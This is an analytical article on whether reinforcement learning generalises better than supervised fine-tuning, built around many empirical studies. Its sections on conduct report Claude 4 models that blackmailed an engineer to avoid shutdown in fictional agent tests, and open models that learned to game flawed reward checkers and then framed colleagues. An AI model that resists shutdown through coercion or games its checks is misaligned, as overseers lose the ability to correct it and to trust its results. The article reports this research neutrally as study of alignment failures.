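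To see the effect of this weighting, suppose training can adjust one number for each prompt, the log-odds of a correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The slope of each function with respect to this number is how strongly training pushes on that prompt. This slope is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $1-p$ for SFT.

| Chance of a correct answer | Chance that eight rollouts differ | Push from GRPO (many rollouts) | Push from SFT |
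|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

GRPO updates the model most strongly on answers of moderate probability, while SFT updates it most strongly on the answers it rates least likely. If the model learns something from the low-probability answers that doesn't transfer, generalisation will be worst under SFT.

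*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* tested this on models that read images. Each model answered every training question eight times. The team called a question easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise, then ran SFT on equal amounts of each kind. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's percentage accuracy at naming the object in a picture.

| SFT data | Ordinary photographs (familiar) | Artistic renditions (OOD) | Photographs that mislead classifiers (OOD) |
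|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Medium and hard examples improved accuracy on familiar pictures equally, but the hard ones lowered accuracy on artistic renditions by 14 points. They also produced the largest gradients, which is consistent with the calculation above. Only 13.5% of the full training set was hard, and adding just 5% of hard examples to the others lowered accuracy on the renditions by 3.7 points.

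The team then compared filtered SFT with GRPO on the full dataset. Averaged over four OOD tests, the same model scored 57.6% with ordinary SFT, 59.5% with GRPO, 60.4% with SFT on medium examples only, and 61.1% with SFT on easy and medium examples. (The paper prints 62.1 for the last figure, but its four scores average 61.1.) Both filtered versions of SFT therefore beat GRPO in this experiment, which mostly used LoRA. When the team trained every weight of a smaller model, filtering closed only about two thirds of the gap between SFT and GRPO on artistic renditions, where SFT scored 35.0%, filtered SFT 45.0% and GRPO 50.6%.

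The best SFT data included easy examples, which GRPO ignores. SFT's gain came from removing the hard examples, so the experiment doesn't show that concentrating on medium-difficulty examples helps in itself. The main tests also asked for short answers, such as the name of an object or its position in a picture. In mathematics, by contrast, a problem can be hard for the model even when its worked solution is easy to follow.

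Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence about hard problems within RL. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* compared GRPO with a plain policy gradient that gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1. When every answer to a problem is wrong, the plain method makes all of them less likely, with no better one to reinforce. GRPO skips such problems. On three mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.9% with the plain method and 56.3% with GRPO. Dropping the problems whose answers were all right or all wrong raised the plain method to 56.4%. In tests of the separate parts, most of the benefit came from dropping the all-wrong problems, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference.

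The exact difficulty of the training problems may not matter much once very easy and very hard ones are excluded. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on one mathematics problem at a time. Test accuracy was similar across problems of different difficulty, but fell sharply when the model initially solved the training problem less than 5% of the time. With problems it solved more than 10% of the time, extra rollouts sped up learning but did not improve final test accuracy.

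GRPO's filter also differs from one applied once before training, because it changes as the model improves. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, measured this while training a 4-billion-parameter model on counting puzzles of mixed difficulty. The share of groups with eight identical rewards rose from 26% to 29% in the first 25 steps to 61% to 70% in the last 25. Problems that were useful at the start had become too easy, and GRPO stopped learning from them without anyone re-sorting the data.

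### What the view predicts

If RL's advantage comes mainly from choosing better data, most of its lead over imitation should disappear when both methods use the same prompts, checker and number of sampled answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is a natural imitation method for this test. It already skips problems for which it finds no correct answer, and a trainer can remove those the model always solves. For a fair comparison, RFT should also draw new samples as the model improves. Any large advantage GRPO still had would have to come from something else, such as learning from wrong answers.

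The prediction is weaker for RLHF. Swamy and colleagues expect a reward model to help even when both methods use the same human comparisons, if labels are limited and good answers are easier to recognise than to produce.

The evidence on RLVR is mixed. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT generalised about as well as RL when it used as many sampled answers, though some of those answers came from a model already trained with RL. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO stayed 8 to 11 points ahead of RFT on new puzzles of the same kind.

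## Human-feedback training on unfamiliar inputs

In the experiments where RL did well on unfamiliar inputs, such as Chu and colleagues' card games, the reward came from an automatic check. RLHF has an extra weakness, because its reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers and may score answers wrongly when the inputs are unlike those in the comparisons. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is the main controlled study of this problem, though it first appeared in 2023 and used models small by current standards. It compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, all built on the same pretrained model, LLaMA 7B.

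### Summaries and instructions

For the first task, the team ran SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries (an appendix lists 92,858 for training), then trained the SFT model further using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05. They also applied best-of-16 sampling to the SFT model, using the same reward model to score the samples. The unfamiliar test inputs were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

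For the second task, following instructions, the researchers used models that an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, had trained from LLaMA 7B. The SFT model had learned from answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and people had then compared the SFT model's own answers. The familiar test used new instructions generated in the same way as the training set. The two unfamiliar tests were AlpacaEval, which draws its instructions from various other datasets, and Sequential Instructions, which the researchers created. Sequential Instructions contains requests with several steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining why each one fits.

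GPT-4 compared each of the model's answers with a reference answer, and the team recorded how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer. A person wrote each reference summary, and text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers for the instructions.

RLHF and best-of-16 both had higher win rates than SFT on every test, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summaries but worse on instructions. RLHF's advantage was much less consistent on the generalisation gap, defined here as the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. The drop in win rate was about the same across methods from Reddit to news, and again from familiar instructions to AlpacaEval. RLHF's drop was clearly smaller than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions.

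GPT-4 also compared the RLHF and SFT models' answers directly. RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, which Kirk and colleagues present as a sign that RLHF generalises better even on AlpacaEval. But in their conclusion they say that, by both measures, RLHF generalises similarly to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts. The safest reading is that neither method clearly generalised better on those shifts.

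Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the distribution shift. One test set is weak evidence for this, and it isn't obvious that Sequential Instructions is a larger shift than AlpacaEval. Text-davinci-003 wrote the Sequential Instructions requests using an adjusted version of the procedure that produced the training set, while AlpacaEval's requests came from other sources. The sequential requests may instead be harder. RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which could have helped them cover every step.

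### The reward model and the judge

The reward model itself coped well with news. It agreed with people's choices on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. People also agree with each other less often about news summaries, roughly 66% of the time compared with 70% for Reddit. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better summary with probability $q$. Two labellers then agree with probability

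$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

so the agreement rates imply that $q$ is about 0.82 for Reddit and 0.78 for news. Even a perfect reward model would match only 82% and 78% of the choices. The real one fell about 6 points short on Reddit and 7 on news, so it barely got worse. Best-of-16 also had the same generalisation gap as SFT, as one would expect if the SFT model wrote worse summaries of news but the reward model still picked the better ones.

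The reliability of GPT-4 as the judge is a bigger worry. On the original human comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The team also checked its judgements of the new models, using 25 inputs from each summarisation test and two human labellers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against the reference summary.

| Test | Judge | RLHF | SFT |
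|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | GPT-4 | 40 | 40 |
| Reddit posts | People | 48 | 40 |
| News articles | GPT-4 | 24 | 8 |
| News articles | People | 30 | 30 |

On news summaries, GPT-4 gave RLHF three times the win rate of SFT (six wins against two), while people rated both methods equally. The sample is much too small to overturn the main result, but the evidence that RLHF produces better news summaries comes from GPT-4, and the only direct human check doesn't confirm it.

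### What RLHF had that SFT lacked

The study's RLHF policy started from the SFT model, so it had already been trained on every example used for SFT. Its further training drew on tens of thousands of human comparisons that SFT never used and, in summarisation, on 192,000 rollouts (750 steps of 256 each). Developers normally apply RLHF this way, so the study helps answer whether the extra stage harms performance on unfamiliar inputs, but it can't establish that RL gains more than SFT from the same information.

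Best-of-16 partly separates these differences, because it uses the same SFT model and the same comparisons without any RL. Its success on news suggests that the preference data alone can account for RLHF's lead over SFT in summarisation. On instructions, where RLHF did better than best-of-16, the RL stage may have helped, although the AlpacaFarm team trained those models under different conditions. The instruction test also put SFT at a disadvantage, because the SFT model imitated text-davinci-003, which also wrote the reference answers, and a perfect imitation could only tie with them.

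Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with five sizes of another model, OPT, splitting the Reddit data by post length, sentiment or forum. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-N again performed best on the unfamiliar half of the data, followed by RLHF and then SFT. In this experiment, a separate reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons scored the summaries. This probably biased the results towards RLHF and best-of-N, since both optimise for scores from a reward model trained on part of the same data.

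### Less varied answers

RLHF also made the summaries less varied. The team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and measured how much they differed. Summaries from the RLHF model shared many more word sequences than those from the SFT model and were much closer in meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

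Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, which researchers call mode collapse. Best-of-16 didn't have this problem on the first two measures, so using a reward model can't be the whole cause. Early tests of the instruction models found no meaningful loss of variety, but Kirk and colleagues suspect that the measures, which suit short texts, don't work well on longer answers.

Goldberg argued that RL, unlike SFT, can accept many good answers to one question, but the trained model may not keep giving many. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and then rescales. When $\beta$ is small, this can turn a slight human preference into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. If the SFT model writes two summaries equally often and their scores differ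 by 0.1, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy would write it $e^{0.1/0.05} \approx 7.4$ times as often as the other.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL coefficients from 0.01 to 1. Stronger penalties generally lowered the win rate, as expected, but they also made summaries of the same post less varied. They should have made them more varied, because a strong enough penalty should leave the policy almost identical to the SFT model, whose summaries are more varied. With $\beta = 1$, the better of the two summaries would be only 1.1 times as likely as the other. The study doesn't explain the result, but the cause is probably how PPO carried out the optimisation rather than the objective itself.

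Kirk and colleagues suspect that some trade-off between generalisation and variety is unavoidable, but that better methods could reduce it. For now, they suggest SFT may suit tasks that need variety, such as writing stories or generating many candidate answers for a checker to filter.

### Which rule the reward teaches

Good scores on new inputs don't show which rule a model has learned, because several rules may fit the training and test data. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) built training sets in which a right rule and a wrong rule earned the same reward, then checked which one the model followed.

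One study used PPO to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. The model was rewarded for positive text if the prompt had a certain target feature, and for negative text if it did not. A second, spurious feature tended to appear alongside the target. In one task, every prompt opened with a rating out of 10. The target was a rating above 6, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. If the two always occur together in training, a model that relies on the word "review" gets the same reward as one that relies on the number. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so the setup resembles RLHF but involves no human preferences.

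Cruz and colleagues expected the model to rely on whichever feature was more "extractable", meaning easier to detect from what the model had learned in pretraining. To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect each feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the classifier and the correct labels. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs fewer bits. When training gave no reason to prefer either feature, models received more reward on test prompts containing only one of them if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. Models tended to follow the wrong rule when the spurious feature was easier to extract.

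The team then added training prompts that had the spurious feature without the target, so that following the wrong rule would lose reward. The model needed more of these prompts when the target was harder to extract. In one task, it did well on new prompts of this kind once they made up 1% of the training prompts. The rating task required 5%, and a task with a harder target required 50%.

In that last task, the model's reward also dropped sharply on prompts with both features. Half the training prompts contained only the spurious feature, a quarter contained both features, and a quarter contained neither, so the target feature appeared in a quarter of them. A model that always wrote negative text would be right on the other three quarters, and Cruz and colleagues think their model may have learned to do this.

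Training included no prompts with only the target. Extra evidence against the spurious feature clearly improved performance on such prompts only in the rating task. The models could therefore learn to ignore the spurious feature in combinations seen in training without learning the intended rule.

Earlier research had found the same bias in supervised fine-tuning, but Cruz and colleagues didn't test that method on their own tasks, so they can't say whether it is more prone to the bias than RL. They also excluded runs in which RL failed to learn even the prompts with neither feature. Larger models may behave differently. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that trial and error alone leads a model to the intended rule.

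### Whether good conduct carries over

The same problem arises when developers train a model to behave well. A model that declines harmful requests in chat might have learned to avoid harm, or only to decline a certain kind of message.

In fictional tests where Anthropic's Claude 4 models worked as agents with access to tools such as email, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in the training. Most of Anthropic's harmlessness training at the time was RLHF on ordinary chat without tool use, which worked well enough for chat but did not carry over reliably to agents. They also considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but RL on harmlessness tasks reduced misconduct even in a model without any of their new training, which makes that less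 likely.

Most of the experiments on fixing the problem used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4 after SFT on different data. The last column is the average rate of misconduct in three tests that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| SFT data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
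| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of similar scenarios, with about 1/28 of the tokens. It looked much less like the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. Answer quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and the misconduct rate was 19% without this step.

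Training on scenarios like the tests also made the tests less trustworthy, because it lowered the rate of misconduct on them without reducing misconduct in separate automated audits. The advice-trained model did best overall in those audits. These results support the view that data matters more than method, since SFT generalised well or badly depending on the examples.

In another supervised approach, before the chat training, the team trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of which resembled the blackmail test. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

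Two of the experiments did involve RL. In one, the team trained several versions of a smaller Claude model on harmlessness tasks, and the benefits of the earlier documents and SFT lasted through this training. In the other, the team left the users' harmful requests unchanged but added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The tools were of no use for the requests, yet misconduct in the agent tests fell somewhat faster during RL. The team also says that the prompts from its SFT experiments had similar effects in RL, but gives no figures.

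A model's earlier training can also change what it learns from fine-tuning, much as it did for GPT-2 in the film reviews. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

Other evidence suggests that narrow fixes can generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Because the agents could propose their own training methods, this is evidence about fine-tuning in general rather than RL in particular.

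Researchers who study Claude's internal workings have had less encouraging experiences. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This remark, too, covers alignment training as a whole. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. But it found less biased reasoning in its newer models, which it suspects is due to changes in its RL and alignment training.

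### When bad conduct carries over

RL can also spread unwanted behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit flawed rewards in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, though this was RL with automatic checks, not RLHF. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the finding at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from GPT-OSS.

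One experiment used RL to train two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with a checker that could be fooled in three ways. In one version, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most settings. In the other version, the models were first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the tricks, and the prompts didn't mention them. Both Olmo models then learned to use the tricks during RL, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

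The spread to other misconduct was much less consistent. In the second version, the worst result was from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test. That test accounts for most of the model's average misconduct rate of 12.8% over six tests, and the rate of framing fell to 39% in a second run. For comparison, the team ran the same RL with the tricks disabled. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more after learning to cheat than after this honest training. The evidence for the smaller one was weaker, because honest training also slightly increased its misconduct. When the team combined the documents with the prompts, three models misbehaved more than their comparison models, but the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved less.

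Some of the misconduct did not come from RL. The larger model in each family already misbehaved more after exposure to the documents, before RL began.

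## Comparisons that give both methods the same data

In most of the experiments that favour RL, including the one by Huan and colleagues, the SFT models were trained on different data from the RL models. Three studies from 2026 tried to compare the methods more fairly. RL clearly beat SFT in one, roughly tied with it in another, and lost to it on reasoning tests in the third. "The same data" can mean the same problems, the same number of answers, or answers from the same source, and each study kept different things equal.

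### A hundred counting puzzles

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on sets of 100, 200 or 500 generated puzzles about counting, graphs and spatial positions. They rated each puzzle's difficulty by how many of ten other models solved it. Sets of mixed difficulty were up to five times as sample-efficient as easy sets, so in the best case 100 mixed puzzles would train the model as well as 500 easy ones. Bauer and colleagues warn that the harder puzzles also differed in other ways, such as their size and number of steps. They trained only with RL, so they didn't test whether imitation would benefit as much from mixed data.

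In October, Chaudhry tested this on the counting puzzles with Qwen3-4B-Base. In each puzzle, the model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then reduce them to a single number. In one hard example, it must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones and then the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median, using the lower of the two middle values. The sorted results are 46, 61, 652, 675, 4,032 and 4,201, so the answer is 652.

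For the imitation method, RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per puzzle from the base model, once, and kept the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with 8 puzzles and 8 answers per puzzle, for 19,200 rollouts. With 100 puzzles, RFT also had 19,200 to choose from. Both methods used the same checker, and there were three training sets:

- **Easy:** 100 puzzles that the base model solved at least six times in eight.
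- **Mixed:** 100 puzzles, about a third each easy, medium and hard.
- **Curated:** the 73 mixed puzzles that the base model solved between one and seven times in eight, which are the ones GRPO could learn from at the start.

Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT on each set and kept the best, but used a single recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain any gap. Chaudhry ran each method three times per set with different random seeds. The table gives average percentage accuracy on 300 new puzzles of the same kind, on which the base model scored 67.3%.

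| Method | Easy | Mixed | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| GRPO's lead | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.9 |

Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, and the results that would refute them, before training began. Of GRPO's three leads in the table, only the one on the curated set comes from a comparison in that plan. That set is also the only one where GRPO had more rollouts than RFT (19,200 against 14,016), but GRPO's lead was similar on the other two sets, so the extra rollouts probably don't explain it.

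A bigger reservation is that RFT barely improved on the base model, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as its lead over no training. This is likely in part because RFT's training data came mostly from puzzles the model could already solve. About a third of the mixed puzzles were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. GRPO made most of its gains on hard puzzles. On the 100 hard test puzzles, the base model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23% and 30%, and GRPO trained on the mixed set 58.0%. Chaudhry acknowledges that limiting the number of answers per puzzle might have helped RFT.

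### Rewards that ignore correctness

Two control runs on the mixed set used GRPO with rewards that did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They are a useful check because, as Hou and colleagues note, other studies have found that even random rewards can improve a model's reasoning. Here, accuracy fell to 47.7% with a random reward and to 63.7% with a reward for stating any clear final answer, compared with 78.7% for the true reward with the same seed.

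Those scores come from always picking the most likely next token. When Chaudhry sampled tokens at random instead, the base model scored 42.5%, and training with a reward for format alone raised this to 60.3%. That is higher than any version of RFT, though GRPO with the true reward reached 70% to 77%. On the GSM8K word problems, the model trained with the format reward scored 93.2%, about the same as the models trained by GRPO with the true reward, while the base model scored 88.0%. The small transfer to word problems may therefore come entirely from learning the format, although each control was run only once.

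GRPO did not widen the range of puzzles the model could solve. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, the base model solved 98.0%, and the GRPO models averaged 95.7% to 96.7%.

### Curated puzzles and repeated sampling

Chaudhry predicted that curating the puzzles would let RFT recover most of GRPO's advantage, as it should if that advantage comes from GRPO's implicit filter. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed one. Re-running the same test on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points, so it is safer to conclude that curating did not help than that it did harm. Curating made no clear difference to GRPO either, which is consistent with the idea that GRPO already does this filtering.

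The filter may also have removed useful examples. It dropped 20 of the 34 hard puzzles because the base model had failed all eight attempts at them, but with 192 samples the model had solved at least 15 of those 20. The filter therefore removed some of the few correct answers to hard puzzles that RFT could have trained on. The result is evidence against this filter more than against filtering in general. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, the best results came from keeping both easy and medium examples, a combination Chaudhry did not test.

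Mixed difficulty seemed to help RFT, by 3.7 points over the easy set. GRPO gained 4.4 points, but its runs on the easy set varied too much for the gain to meet the registered criterion. The benefit that Bauer and colleagues found is therefore probably not specific to RL.

To test how much GRPO gains by sampling from the improving model, Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on the curated puzzles, each time sampling from the latest model. This reached 70.1%, closing 3.2 points (about 30%) of the 10.9-point gap. The figure is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points (2% to 57% of the gap) and repeated RFT also trained for more steps.

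The rest of the gap could arise because GRPO learns from wrong answers, draws new samples 300 times rather than three, or uses a higher learning rate. Chaudhry points out that Xiong and colleagues found a version of RFT competitive with GRPO when it sampled from the current model at every iteration and used about 860,000 problems. Three rounds on 73 puzzles may be too few to show how much fresh sampling can help.

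### Answers that ran out of room

Chaudhry also tested the models on harder puzzles, with more steps and wider ranges than any in training. GRPO led RFT by 3 to 8 points on this out-of-distribution test, but the lead means little because the test counted any answer that reached the 4,352-token limit as wrong. GRPO had trained the models to write longer answers, and 20% to 55% of their answers in each run reached the limit.

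Of the two models trained on the mixed set, the GRPO model scored 30.8% with 47.5% of its answers cut off, and the RFT model scored 27.3% with 12.2% cut off. If all of RFT's unfinished answers would have been right and all of GRPO's wrong, RFT would lead by 8.7 points. In the opposite case, GRPO would lead by 51 points. We therefore can't tell from this result which method generalised better. On the ordinary test puzzles, where far fewer answers were cut off, GRPO leads by at least 6 points even under the assumption least favourable to it.

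Doubling the limit at test time gave GRPO an 11.5-point lead on the harder puzzles among models trained on the curated set. GRPO may therefore have a real out-of-distribution advantage, but it still hit the limit on 11% to 31% of these puzzles.

### As many answers for SFT as for RL

Hou and colleagues studied transfer from mathematics to other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others, which covered subjects such as science, medicine, planning and Chinese-language exams. RL with eight rollouts per problem raised the average score on the mathematics benchmarks from 42.7 to 50.9 and on the other twelve from 33.8 to 43.8.

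The answers used for SFT came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and from the model already trained with RL. With one correct answer per problem, SFT roughly matched RL in mathematics but did much worse on the other benchmarks. This is the familiar result, but the RL model had trained on eight times as many answers.

The team then increased SFT's training data to 39,623 correct answers, as many as RL had produced, which greatly improved SFT's results outside mathematics. Next, they added 98,641 wrong answers to match RL's total of about 138,000. SFT trained the model to imitate the wrong answers in the same way as the correct ones. The table gives the average over the twelve other benchmarks, on which RL scored 43.8.

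| Source of SFT's answers | One correct answer per problem | About 138,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT with the 90/10 mixture averaged 0.6 points higher than RL, and the paper concludes that it generalises better. A tie is a safer reading, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the test questions alone and there were no repeat runs to show how much the training itself varies. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50 and scored 42.6, against 42.5 for RL.

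SFT also depended on RL for this result, since the RL-trained model wrote 90% of the answers in the winning mixture. With 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT was still 7 points behind. Anyone following this recipe would have to run RL first, then sample new answers and train again, so the method saves no rollouts. The result does count against the idea that imitation can only produce memorisation, because SFT reproduced nearly all of the transfer once it was given the RL-trained model's answers.

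Surprisingly, the wrong answers did no harm. Hou and colleagues suggest that most of the reasoning in them was sound, and two models that checked samples of 10,000 rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of them. When the team replaced about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones, the average score went from 43.7 to 43.4. The lack of harm is also some evidence against the view that RL transfers well because it penalises mistakes, since SFT made those mistakes more likely and still did as well as RL on other subjects.

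### Why more answers helped

Training on more answers also takes more computation, which could have explained the better transfer. To check this, the team repeated smaller datasets until the amount of training was about the same as with the full set. Transfer was still worse, so having more distinct answers mattered.

Hou and colleagues think larger sets help by including rare ways of solving a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each answer, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods. The RL-trained model's answers covered 101 of them with one answer per problem and 132 with eight. A model trained only on answers that used common methods used the rare ones less often on other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it used them in 40 correct answers, compared with 108 for a model trained on all the methods. These counts don't show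 how much the rare methods raised accuracy.

The paper also analyses a one-layer toy model in which each question has $K$ correct answers, one common in the SFT data and the others rare. RL rewards every correct answer equally and learns to give each a probability of about $1/K$, while SFT favours the common one. On new prompts for which only one of the $K$ answers is right, RL's error is of order $K^{-3}$. SFT does equally well if that answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to its question. If that share was $1/K$ or less, SFT gives the right answer at most half the time.

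This toy model explains how SFT could succeed with more varied data, but it makes RL easier than it is in practice. Its version of RL uses the exact expected reward over all possible answers, whereas real RL has to sample a rare answer before it can reinforce it.

### How much of the score is answer format

Some of the scores outside mathematics are too low to measure knowledge. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would get about 10%. The base model scored 9.2% and RL raised this to 45.7%, but SFT on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B lowered it to 1.1%, well below chance. The SFT model was probably answering in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, or not finishing its answers.

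The base model's 9.2% is also misleadingly low. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on a sample of MMLU-Pro questions, with a prompt that asked for the answer's letter in a box, and it scored 34.8%. Measured from that baseline, RL gained about 11 points rather than 36. The two tests differed in other details, so the comparison is rough.

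The pattern is the same on a related test, MMLU-Pro+, where the base model scored 21.0%, rising to 31.8% after RL and falling to 0.8% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. These two tests have a large effect on the average, so the last column below gives the average without them. All the SFT models in this table trained on one answer per problem.

| Training | All twelve benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
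|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |

RL's lead over the best SFT mixture shrinks from nearly 4 points to almost nothing, even though SFT gets no extra data. Its lead over SFT trained on Qwen3-14B's answers shrinks from 9 points to 3. So most of SFT's apparent failure to generalise comes from two closely related tests on which something went badly wrong with the answers. Giving SFT more data may have helped partly by fixing that problem. Failing to answer a multiple-choice question properly is a much narrower defect than losing the ability to reason about other subjects.

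### When SFT generalises

In a study that appeared in April, Ren and colleagues asked when SFT on long reasoning transfers to other subjects. Like Huan and colleagues, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B; they used 20,480 solutions. One pass through the data gave much the same disappointing result as before, so they continued for eight passes. The table gives percentage scores averaged over three runs.

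| Test | Before | After a quarter of a pass | After one pass | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

Every score fell at first, then recovered and passed its starting point, apparently because the model picked up the length of the example solutions before it learned to use the reasoning in them. It wrote an average of 27,300 tokens per MMLU-Pro question after a quarter of a pass, close to the limit of 32,768, and 4,100 by the end.

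This could also help explain the very low scores in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, whose SFT runs made one pass at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Ren and colleagues found that a single pass at that rate hurt transfer more than a single pass at a rate five times higher, with the model scoring 40.5% on the instruction-following test at the lower rate and 54.3% at the higher one.

The two studies' results on repetition both make sense if a model needs to train on a problem several times and learns more when the solution is different each time. With the number of training steps fixed, Ren and colleagues got 59.9% on the science test from eight passes over 2,500 examples, but only 46.8% from one pass over 20,000. Hou and colleagues found that new answers worked better than repeated ones, which seems to conflict with that result, but their largest dataset had about eight answers to each problem,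 so the model still trained on every problem about eight times.

Longer training helped only with good data. Ren and colleagues kept the same problems but replaced the solutions with short ones written by people, which were of mixed quality and often skipped steps. The programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Short solutions by Qwen3-32B, with the long reasoning removed, raised the score slightly, from 37.5% to 40.3%.

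The content of the training problems mattered less than one might expect. The team also trained the model only on long worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its score on AIME problems rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. Countdown is very similar to the card game in which Chu and colleagues found that SFT failed when the rules changed. The SFT examples in Chu and colleagues' study did not include long reasoning, so the model had no searching or checking to copy.

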